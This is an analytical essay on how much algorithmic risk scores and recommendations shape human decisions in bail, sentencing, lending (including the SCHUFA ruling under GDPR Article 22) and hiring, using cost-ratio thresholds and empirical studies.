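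Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the tool decided alone. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen its recommendations imposed cash bail in 25%. Following it every time would have led to more needless cash bail without reliably preventing more crime. Judges were reliably better than the tool if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. If the release is instead four times as bad, as with the weights of 1 and 4 in the earlier examples, the data do not settle whether the judges or the tool did better. The tool was not reliably better at any ratio they tried, from 1/100 to 100.

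They also looked for cases in which showing judges the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would reduce wrong decisions by only about one per hundred cases.

The Utah trial of Imai and colleagues, with 9,855 cases, took place in much stricter courts. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. Without the tool, they released only 18% of defendants without requiring cash bail, although the tool would have recommended this for about two-thirds. The table covers only defendants for whom the tool favoured release and is calculated from the trial's published percentages. "New arrest" covers a two-year period and includes citations for offences that can carry jail time.

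| Per 100 defendants whom the tool favoured releasing | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 18.2 | 24.8 |
| Released, new arrest | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Cash bail, no new arrest | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| Cash bail, new arrest | 11.2 | 10.6 |

Seeing the tool raised releases from about 20 to 28 per 100, an increase of roughly 40% that is too large to be chance. Releases of people who were not arrested again rose by about 6.6 per 100, so by the reasoning from Dane County, needless cash bail fell by the same amount. Releases followed by a new arrest rose by about 1.3 per 100.

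If a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless cash bail, the extra missed dangers did as much harm as about 5.4 needless bails. The tool avoided 6.6 needless bails, so it did slightly more good than harm. It would break even if a missed danger were about five times as bad. These estimates are rough, as the increase in missed dangers could plausibly be between 0.5 and 2 per 100. Even so, a recommendation can change one error much more than the other, and saying whether decisions improved requires judging how bad each error is.

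Utah judges still imposed cash bail on about 72% of the people the tool had recommended releasing. When the tool recommended against release, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference. Judges released about 16% of those defendants when they saw it and 15% when they didn't.

### Why the bail studies disagree

The algorithm did worse than the judges in Dane County and better than nearly all of them in the mid-Atlantic city, but the studies make different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the tool at its own threshold, which was stricter than the judges' and so produced more needless cash bail. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate. A tool can therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still make worse decisions if its threshold is badly set. The two places also used different algorithms, and judges in one may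 be more skilled than in the other.

The Kentucky and Dane County findings are easier to reconcile. Albright's Kentucky study measured whether decisions changed, while the Dane County study by Ben-Michael and colleagues measured whether they became more accurate. A recommendation can change many decisions without improving accuracy if it reduces one type of error but increases the other by about as much.

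The effect on decisions also seems to depend on whether the advice is more lenient than the judge. In Kentucky and Utah, judges were much stricter than the recommendations, and many became more lenient. In Dane County, judges already released most of the people the tool recommended releasing, so its advice could do little to make them more lenient. This fits Albright's idea of cover, but the Utah evidence can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk scores. Judges there saw either both or neither, so the scores alone may have reassured some of those who saw both.

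These studies offer little support for the worry that a warning forces judges to jail people. If judges were driven mainly by fear of releasing a dangerous person, recommendations for caution should have the strongest effect. In Utah they had almost no effect, though judges were already imposing cash bail on 85% of those defendants, which left little room for an increase. In Dane County they made judges somewhat stricter, but judges still rejected nearly half of them. *Man and machine* concludes from its wider review that algorithms have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. That seems right about how often judges follow recommendations, but it understates how much a lenient recommendation can change a strict court's decisions.

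### Virginia's risk scores at sentencing

Virginia introduced a risk assessment at sentencing in 2003, mainly to send fewer low-risk people to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though judges often departed from the recommendations. The study found no detectable overall reduction in imprisonment or gain in public safety.

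The recommendations were not binding, and an earlier version of the study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less as the years passed. If judges had followed the scores mainly for fear of contradicting the tool, there would be no obvious reason for that fear to fade. They may have learned that nobody punished them for an override, or they may have stopped finding the scores useful.

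It is unclear which error became more common. Imprisoning high scorers more and low scorers less should reduce both missed dangers and needless imprisonment. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges reserve prison for people likely to reoffend. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending was slightly higher and young people received longer sentences. These results depend on the assumption that people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning them, the increase in reoffending would be larger than the simulation shows.

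Overrides are harder to assess at sentencing than at bail hearings, as cases involving young people show. Young offenders tend to reoffend more, so a risk tool gives them high scores, but many judges think young people deserve less punishment for the same crime. Suppose needless imprisonment costs 1 and a missed danger costs 4, and a judge adds 0.5 to the cost of imprisoning a 19-year-old, whether or not they would reoffend. The threshold for prison is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 4), or 30%, compared with 20% for someone older. If a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old both have a 25% risk, the judge sends only the 40-year-old to prison, overriding the tool for the 19-year-old despite fully agreeing with its prediction.

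*Man and machine* also reports that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges in Virginia departed from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations alone would explain. Discretion let judges consider what defendants deserved, but it may also have let in bias. Making the recommendations binding would have restricted both.

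### When the recommended sentence is a mistake

Judges' sentences often resemble the recommended ones, but this could be because judges and the people who write the guidelines have similar views. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) separated the influence of recommendations from this agreement by using calculation errors in Maryland's sentencing guidelines. Officials there worked out each advisory sentence on a worksheet, and about one worksheet in ten contained a mistake.

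An arithmetic mistake in a recommendation gives the judge no information about the crime or the defendant. If two similar defendants receive different recommendations only because of such a mistake, and their sentences also differ, the recommendation must have influenced the judge. According to Albright's summary, recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low did affect sentences.

The influence was partial, so the guidelines were not binding, and it varied by type of crime. For violent offences, judges responded more to recommendations that were too low than to ones that were too high. For property offences, which judges see often, there was no evidence that the mistakes mattered. This is consistent with judges relying on advice when their own information is weak, whereas a general fear of deviating from the guidelines should also have affected property cases.

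Arithmetic errors on the worksheet led some defendants to serve more time than the guidelines intended and others to serve less, depending on whether the recommended sentence was too high or too low. Neither outcome counts as a false positive or a false negative, because the guidelines set a deserved punishment as well as managing risk. The clearest standard for an error here is the sentence the worksheet would have recommended if the sum had been done correctly. The study can't show why judges followed a wrong number. They may have trusted it, or they may have known that they would have to defend a sentence outside the recommended range.

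### What *State v. Loomis* allowed and forbade

Courts have also had to decide how much influence a risk score may lawfully have. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting he denied taking part in. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high-risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating among other reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

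Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check how it had produced the score. He also objected that the score was based on how groups behave and took account of sex. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

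The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when they:

- look for low-risk offenders whom they could keep out of prison
- assess whether someone could live safely under supervision in the community
- set the conditions of probation or supervision

The court forbade judges to use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must include warnings that, among other things, the method is secret, the score identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

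These rules treat the two errors differently. They encourage judges to use a low score as a reason to avoid prison but forbid them to use a high score as the reason for imposing it. This suits a legal system that treats undeserved punishment as especially serious. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a judge who decides that someone can't live safely in the community will usually send them to prison.

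A COMPAS score therefore cannot legally bind a Wisconsin judge, but it could still do so in practice, because the rules apply to the reasons a judge gives and not to how often the judge follows the score. Almost every file contains something that could support a prison sentence, such as a previous conviction or the seriousness of the crime. A judge who would have chosen probation without the score can impose prison instead, cite those facts, and comply with *Loomis*. The required warnings may help more, since a judge who rejects a high score can point to them if the decision turns out badly, much as the AI's false-alarm rate helped radiologists with mock jurors. To find out whether the score changes sentences despite the rules, researchers would have to compare similar cases in which judges did and did not see it, as the bail trials did.

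## When does a credit score decide the loan?

Lenders can make the same two errors as bail judges, but they can calculate how much money each error costs them. Suppose a bank lends €10,000 and expects to earn €1,000 on the loan after its own costs. If the borrower defaults (stops repaying), the bank recovers half of the money and loses €5,000. If the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses only the €1,000 profit. A default therefore costs the bank five times as much as a wrongful refusal, so the bank loses less on average by refusing when the risk of default exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6.

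The same ratio appears in the German credit dataset, which researchers have used for decades to test scoring methods. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg supplied the records of 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good and 300 bad. The dataset's cost matrix assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad borrower, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to a correct decision. Approving everyone is right 70% of the time but has a total cost of 1,500, while refusing everyone is right 30% of the time and has a total cost of 700. A model can therefore look good on accuracy alone and still be worse for the lender than refusing every applicant.

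No real bank would do better by refusing everyone, at least not for long. Refusing everyone looks sensible in the dataset because it was built to contain a larger share of bad borrowers than the bank had. This also distorts a model's risk estimates. If 5% of the bank's actual borrowers were bad, a model trained on the dataset without correction would give a score of 1/6 to someone whose true risk was about 2.4%. A bank that applied the 1/6 threshold to those scores would turn away many profitable customers.

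The matrix is a convention for comparing models, and actual costs vary from loan to loan. If the bank can seize a car or house worth most of the debt, a default might cost it only €2,000, which would raise the threshold to 1/3. If an unsecured loan would earn the bank €500 when repaid but lose it the full €10,000 on default, the threshold is just under 5%.

Unlike a judge, a lender can also charge riskier people more. If a higher interest rate doubled the bank's earnings on the first loan, from €1,000 to €2,000, the threshold would rise from 17% to 29%. But higher payments are harder to keep up, and they drive away safe borrowers who can get a better rate elsewhere. Lenders therefore refuse some people who are willing to pay more.

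### What the refused applicant loses

The bank's calculation leaves out the effect on applicants the bank rejects. Someone who would have repaid may have to borrow from a more expensive lender or go without the car they need to get to a new job. The table keeps the bank's costs of 1 and 5 and adds invented values for the applicant.

| Costs counted | Wrongful refusal | Default | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
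| The bank's only | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Also a loss of 1 to a wrongly refused applicant | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Also a loss of 4 to a wrongly refused applicant | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Also a loss of 1 to a wrongly refused applicant and 2 to a borrower who defaults | 2 | 7 | 22% |

The last row matters because a default can also harm the borrower, through debt collectors and a damaged credit record. However, society as a whole loses less than the bank does, because the borrower has already spent some of the lost money on something useful.

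With the costs in the second row, the bank refuses people whose risk is between 17% and 29% because it would lose money on them, even though they would get a loan if everyone's losses counted. Better predictions would not close this gap. Someone would have to cover part of the bank's losses, as governments do when they guarantee loans to small businesses.

How much a refusal hurts an applicant also depends on whether other lenders refuse too. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 30% of the good applicants in some group. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has about a 1 in 400 chance of five refusals. If all five rely on the same score, the chance is 30%. An error in a shared score therefore harms the applicant much more than the same error by one bank, though each bank's own loss is unchanged.

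### Would the refused applicant have repaid?

A bank learns about every default on its own loans, but it rarely learns that someone it refused would have repaid. All 1,000 people in the German dataset had received a loan, so the data contain no refused applicants. This is the selective labels problem again, except that a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency may record whether they repay. Even then, repaying a €2,000 loan from another lender is weak evidence that the person could have repaid €10,000.

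Lenders use reject inference to estimate how many refused applicants would have defaulted. The simplest method assumes that they would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same score, for example 20% of the time. But if staff approved the accepted applicants partly because of reassuring facts that the score left out, the refused ones were probably riskier. A lender can then assume a higher rate, such as 30%, by labelling 30% of the refused applicants as defaulters and training the next model on both groups. Records of accepted borrowers cannot be used to check whether 30% is right, so the new model may only reproduce the lender's guess.

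A bank can gather evidence about the default risk of people it would normally refuse by lending to a random sample of them. If it thinks a group has a 20% risk, it should expect 20 defaults among 100 test loans, losing 100 units on them and earning 80 on the rest. The test's expected cost is therefore 20 units, or €20,000 in the example. If the group's true risk turns out to be 12%, every later hundred loans will earn 28 units. One hundred test loans may be too few to find this out, because chance alone can easily move the observed default rate by four percentage points in either direction.

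Even without such tests, a lender soon tightens a score that is too generous, because borrowers default. But if the score is too harsh on some group, the lender stops lending to its members and no longer collects the data that would expose the error. The lender also has too little reason to pay for tests, because it bears their full cost while the newly accepted borrowers receive part of the benefit.

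### When loan officers change the answer

Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a low-side override, a loan officer approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off. In a high-side override, the officer refuses an applicant whose score is above it. Only a low-side override produces a loan whose outcome the bank can track.

Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own rating models to calculate their capital requirements must document overrides and who was responsible for them. They must also analyse how the affected loans performed, both overall and for each person responsible. In the United States, bank examiners check overrides for signs of discrimination, since a loan officer might make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others.

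Such records can show which officers have good judgement, but they can also produce a deviation penalty. Consider an officer who approves 20 people with low scores because other evidence puts their risk of default at 15%. The approvals are right because this is below the break-even rate of 1/6, or about 17%. On average, 17 of the loans are repaid and earn 17 units, while 3 default and lose 15. But if the bank's usual default rate is 3%, the officer's rate is five times as high and looks alarming. A fair reviewer would compare it with the break-even rate instead. An officer who expects to be judged against the bank's usual rate will stop approving these applicants.

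Discretion can improve lending when people know something useful. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment on an AI-based lending platform. They gave some lenders a slider to adjust the model's assessment, which led to better credit outcomes than the model alone. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Lenders may be better than judges at telling when a model is wrong because they have their own money at stake and find out which of their borrowers failed to pay.

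People can also use weaker evidence when they can adjust a decision than when they must choose yes or no. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk at 25%, and the loan officer has favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That evidence lowers the risk to 18%, which is still just above the threshold, so an officer who can only approve or refuse must refuse, while one who can adjust the terms can offer a smaller loan. A recommendation is therefore less likely to be binding in practice when people can depart from it by degrees.

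Scores may even encourage people to gather evidence. For *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomised trial at a bank that lends to small businesses. Its credit committees became more productive with scores, and members worked harder even when they only expected a score to become available. People may prepare more carefully if a score could reveal that they had overlooked something, although a deviation penalty can make it pointless to look for evidence, as with the judge who stops phoning employers.

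A bank can forbid overrides and still not get the decisions its model was meant to produce. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a lender that based decisions on the score alone and whose officers had an incentive to make more loans. When an application fell short, officers increasingly re-entered it with different information until it passed. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. The follow rate would have looked perfect, because officers changed the recommendation instead of rejecting it. Their incentives also encouraged them to lend too much, unlike the fear of blame for a default, which leads to lending too little.

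### The SCHUFA case

A score can also decide a loan when the company that calculates it doesn't lend money. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about consumers, including a score for how likely each person is to pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom court documents call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

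SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If the score meant an 85.96% chance of repaying, her risk of default was about 14%. A bank would then have lent to her if a default cost it five times as much as a wrongful refusal, but not if a default cost more than about six times as much.

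The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

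It was unclear who, if anyone, had made an automated decision about OQ. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, but the lender granted or refused the loan, and a person may have made the final decision. Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* that a bank employee did make it, and that companies had generally believed Article 22 did not apply to them when a person made the final decision.

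In December 2023, the Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision. It reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. SCHUFA produces that result automatically, by profiling the person.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the score has a significant effect on the applicant.

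Article 22 therefore applies to the agency when a lender "draws strongly" on its score to make, carry out or end a contract. A different answer would have left a gap in applicants' protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because the score would not have counted as a "decision", and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't know how agencies calculate scores.

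The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was thus unlawful unless an exception covered it. The Wiesbaden court had identified only one possible basis for an exception, a German law on credit scores, and doubted that it was enough because it regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them. The EU Court left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

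### Does relying heavily on a score make it binding?

The Court's test resembles the idea of an effectively binding recommendation in that a score can decide the loan even though a person is free to reject the score. But the Court looked at how often a poor score led to refusal, while the cost-based account depends on what evidence would change the lender's mind and how likely the lender is to have it.

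In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with poor scores, 30 would default. If refusing a good applicant costs the bank 1 and approving a bad one costs it 5, the bank should approve an applicant only if it has favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio above 30/70 × 5, or about 2.1. If 40% of the good applicants but only 20% of the bad ones can show that they have held the same job for years, the ratio is 2, so the evidence falls just short. Of the 34 applicants with steady jobs, 28 are good and 6 are bad, so refusing them all costs the bank 28 and approving them all costs it 30.

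If steady jobs are the best evidence the bank is likely to see, the poor score is effectively binding, even if no loan officer fears blame. Once each wrongly refused applicant's own loss of 1 is included, refusing the 34 applicants costs 56, while approving them still costs 30. The bank is right to refuse them if it counts only its own losses, but by social costs this is over-adherence. The Court's test would give the same answer about whether the score decides the loan, since the bank refuses everyone with a poor score.

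The two tests give different results for a bank that already knows about the applicants' missed payments from its own accounts. Suppose it would have refused 95 of the 100 without any score. It still refuses almost everyone with a poor score, but the score changes few of its decisions. As with judges who agree with a risk tool, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the score influenced the decisions. Comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off would give better evidence, provided officers had not adjusted applications to get them over it.

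A low refusal rate can mislead as well. Another bank might approve 30 of the 100 applicants because they can offer a house as security, and refuse the other 70 on the score alone. It could truthfully say that a poor score often doesn't lead to refusal, even though the score still decides the loan for applicants with nothing to offer as security.

The finding about OQ's case concerned only poor scores. A bank may refuse someone with an excellent score because their income is too low for the repayments, so a poor score can decide the loan even if an excellent one does not.

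Unlike the cost-based account, Article 22 does not depend on whether following the score is a mistake. Nearly always following an extremely accurate score may be the best policy, but the applicant still has a right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. This makes sense for someone like OQ, who believed that some of her data were wrong, because a score can be accurate on average even when there is an error in one person's file.

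In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing question the ruling's factual premise. In their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors as well as the score. They expect Article 22 not to apply to an agency if lenders give those factors significant weight. But a promise to consider other factors doesn't change what a default costs the lender. A loan officer can read the whole application and still find nothing strong enough to outweigh a poor score.

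The practical objection on Verfassungsblog is harder to answer. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. Agencies must inform people before processing their data, but at that point they may not know how each lender will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. The article cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the later use. Such a rule is easier to apply, but it would also give agencies duties for scores that hardly affect anyone.

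### Later rulings and the proposed change to Article 22

On the same day as the main SCHUFA ruling, the Court limited the data that can go into a score. SCHUFA had kept records of people's discharge from insolvency for three years, although Germany's public register showed them for only six months. As Boardman and Lölfing explain, the Court held that German law had already settled when a person's interest in a fresh start outweighs the public's interest in the information, so a private company could not keep the records for longer. Lawmakers had in effect weighed the harm to borrowers against the harm to lenders and removed a predictor that lenders might have found useful.

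In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a customer can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but providing a complicated formula is not. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

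This makes it easier to expose wrongful refusals based on errors in the credit record. If applicants learn that a missed payment lowered their score when they had in fact paid, they can prove the mistake within weeks.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then defend an automatic refusal without showing that its loan officers could not have made the decision. The proposal would also replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them.

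The proposal would mainly have made the contract exception easier to use. It is less clear whether a credit agency could benefit, since the agency is not a party to the loan. The proposal would not have directly reversed the SCHUFA ruling, because it kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", and a score that lenders rely on heavily could still meet that description.

The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, resisted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject". It also moved the clarification about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but isn't binding in the same way, as Barczentewicz explains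 in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). He regrets this, and his institute had lobbied for looser data rules.

That draft would also have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. The Board could then say how much reliance on a score is too much. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of credit scoring, starting in December 2027 under a deal reached in May.

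EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. For now, the original Article 22 remains in force, and a credit score can still count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

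## Do hiring managers override good advice or follow bad advice?

In one large study, managers seem to have overridden a useful job test too often, while in a later experiment people followed racially biased advice up to 90% of the time. The overriding is surprising because managers who fear blame should be reluctant to hire anyone a tool recommends rejecting. A bad hire usually comes to light within months, and everyone knows who made the choice, but a company rarely learns that someone it rejected would have done well.

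### Screening and the final choice

Employers usually choose in stages, and the costs of error change from one stage to the next. At the first screening, a recruiter or a program decides which applicants to interview. Software often does much of this work because there are so many applications. People suing Workday, which sells recruiting software, say it handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers through it (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

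Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour or two, while hiring one can waste months of wages and training. The costs to the company in the table are invented. The last column is the cost ratio for a "reject" recommendation, which is the cost of accepting an unsuitable applicant divided by the cost of rejecting a good one.

| Stage | Accepting an unsuitable applicant | Rejecting a good applicant | Reject if the chance of being unsuitable is above | Cost ratio for "reject" |
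|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 1 | 4 | 80% | 1/4 |
| Final choice | 20 | 5 | 20% | 4 |

With these costs, an applicant who is 50% likely to be unsuitable should get an interview, but should not get the job unless the interview goes well. A recruiter should be much more willing to override "reject" at the first stage than at the final one.

Two things can make strict screening more sensible for the company. One is that interviews miss some unsuitable applicants. If one unsuitable interviewee in ten gets the job, the expected loss from a wrong interview rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold falls from 80% to 57%. The other is that the company may have so many good applicants that losing one hardly matters. If that loss is 0.25 instead of 4, and the loss from a wrong interview is again 1, the threshold is 20%. But a good applicant who gets no interview still loses just as much, so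 a tool that wrongly rejects many people can suit the employer and still do a lot of harm.

The recruiter's own incentives have a similar effect, because a hiring manager will complain about a weak candidate but not about a strong one they never met. If only one wrongful rejection in ten has consequences for the recruiter, the threshold for rejecting a candidate at screening is 29% instead of 80%.

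### Managers who overrode a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Bad hires were a constant problem. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

The companies began using an online test that asked applicants about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red, in effect recommending that managers hire greens before yellows and yellows before reds. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

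Different locations introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare similar workers hired with and without it. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed in the job by just over 25%. The test therefore provided useful information, and at least some managers used it.

The study's main question was what happened when managers went against the ratings. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and colleagues say a manager makes an "exception" by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes without a job, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. They look for exceptions within a pool, which is everyone a manager was considering for jobs at one location in one month. The exception rate for a pool is

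(Y × g + R × (g + y)) / M.

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants who got jobs, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants who did not. The top line counts every pair in which the lower-rated person got a job and the higher-rated one didn't. M is the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced from that pool.

Suppose a manager has four jobs to fill and ten applicants, of whom the test rates five green, three yellow and two red. The worst choice, by the test, is to hire both reds and two yellows, which leaves out five greens and one yellow. Each yellow hired forms a pair with each of the five higher-rated applicants left out, and each red with each of six, so M is 2 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 22. A manager who hires three greens and one red leaves out two greens and three yellows. All five rated higher than the red, which makes five pairs and an exception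 rate of 5/22, or 23%.

The average rate in the study was 22%. A manager who ignored the ratings and hired at random would have a rate of about 32% in a pool with the study's average mix of colours and average hiring rate. So the typical manager's choices were closer to ignoring the test than to following it strictly.

Managers might make exceptions for good or bad reasons. An interview could reveal a strength that the test missed, or the manager could simply like the applicant or misread them. Hoffman and colleagues represent this with a manager who values each applicant at

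(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where a is the applicant's value to the company and b is whatever else appeals to the manager. The manager sees b and has a rough private impression of a. When k is 0, the manager wants only what the company wants and makes exceptions only on useful private information, so a manager who makes more of them should end up with better workers. When k is higher, the manager also makes exceptions that lead to worse hires. The term covers honest mistakes as well as favouritism, since an overconfident interviewer also gives weight to the wrong things.

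The results suggest that managers override the test for bad reasons. Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less at locations where managers often overrode it. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

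Some managers may have made many exceptions because their green applicants happened to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed in the job about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be chance. These comparisons include only applicants who were still available and hired later, so they can't show how the rest would have done.

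The data also do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager hires a yellow, the manager followed the test but appears to have made an exception. Locations with unattractive jobs could then have both more apparent exceptions and shorter stays. Comparing within locations reduces this problem, and the results hold in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where the manager was less likely to run out of willing greens. But the managers were not part of an experiment, so some of the difference between them may have other causes.

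Length of stay is an imperfect measure of quality too, because a good worker may leave early for a better job. Managers could have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. Six of the companies recorded output per hour for some workers, about a quarter of all hires. Among those workers, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

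A manager with a fixed number of jobs gives up one applicant to hire another. If the manager wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts the test's choice, the company gets the worse of the two workers, so both errors cost it about the same. With a cost ratio near 1, an override makes sense whenever the manager's choice is more likely than not to be the better worker. The exceptions in this study probably did harm because too many of them didn't meet even that low standard. The managers had little chance to notice, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

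### Résumé screeners who followed biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem. In its experiment, 528 US adults chose applicants to interview for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,526 sets of choices.

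In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The résumés signalled race through men's names and membership of student or cultural associations. These four were about equally qualified, according to ratings Wilson and colleagues had collected from other people. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants chose three of the four qualified applicants, so they always favoured one racial group by two to one.

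Participants saw no AI advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI with no racial bias, moderate bias and severe bias, in random order. The moderate bias was based on the rates at which three real language models preferred White applicants, or on the same rates with the groups reversed. With severe bias, the AI recommended both members of one group and nobody from the other. The table shows how often participants chose two White applicants and one from the other group.

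| AI advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No racial bias | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Without AI or with unbiased AI, participants showed no reliable racial preference. With severely biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and 85% for poorly paid ones. The direction of the bias made little difference, so participants were not just using the AI as an excuse for a preference they already had.

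Even people who thought little of the advice often followed it. Among those who called the recommendations poor, advice severely biased against White applicants for well-paid jobs still cut the probability of choosing mostly White applicants by about 45 percentage points. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status may also have influenced choices. Participants who took it before screening made somewhat less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards, with shifts of about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

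The four applicants in this experiment were about equally good, so no single decision was clearly a mistake for the employer, even if the AI broke the tie. The advice does harm when many people break ties the same way. If participants chose without bias, each qualified applicant would have a 75% chance of an interview. When 90% of participants follow severely biased advice, the chance is 95% for someone in the favoured group and 55% for someone in the other. The second rate is 58% of the first, and a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination.

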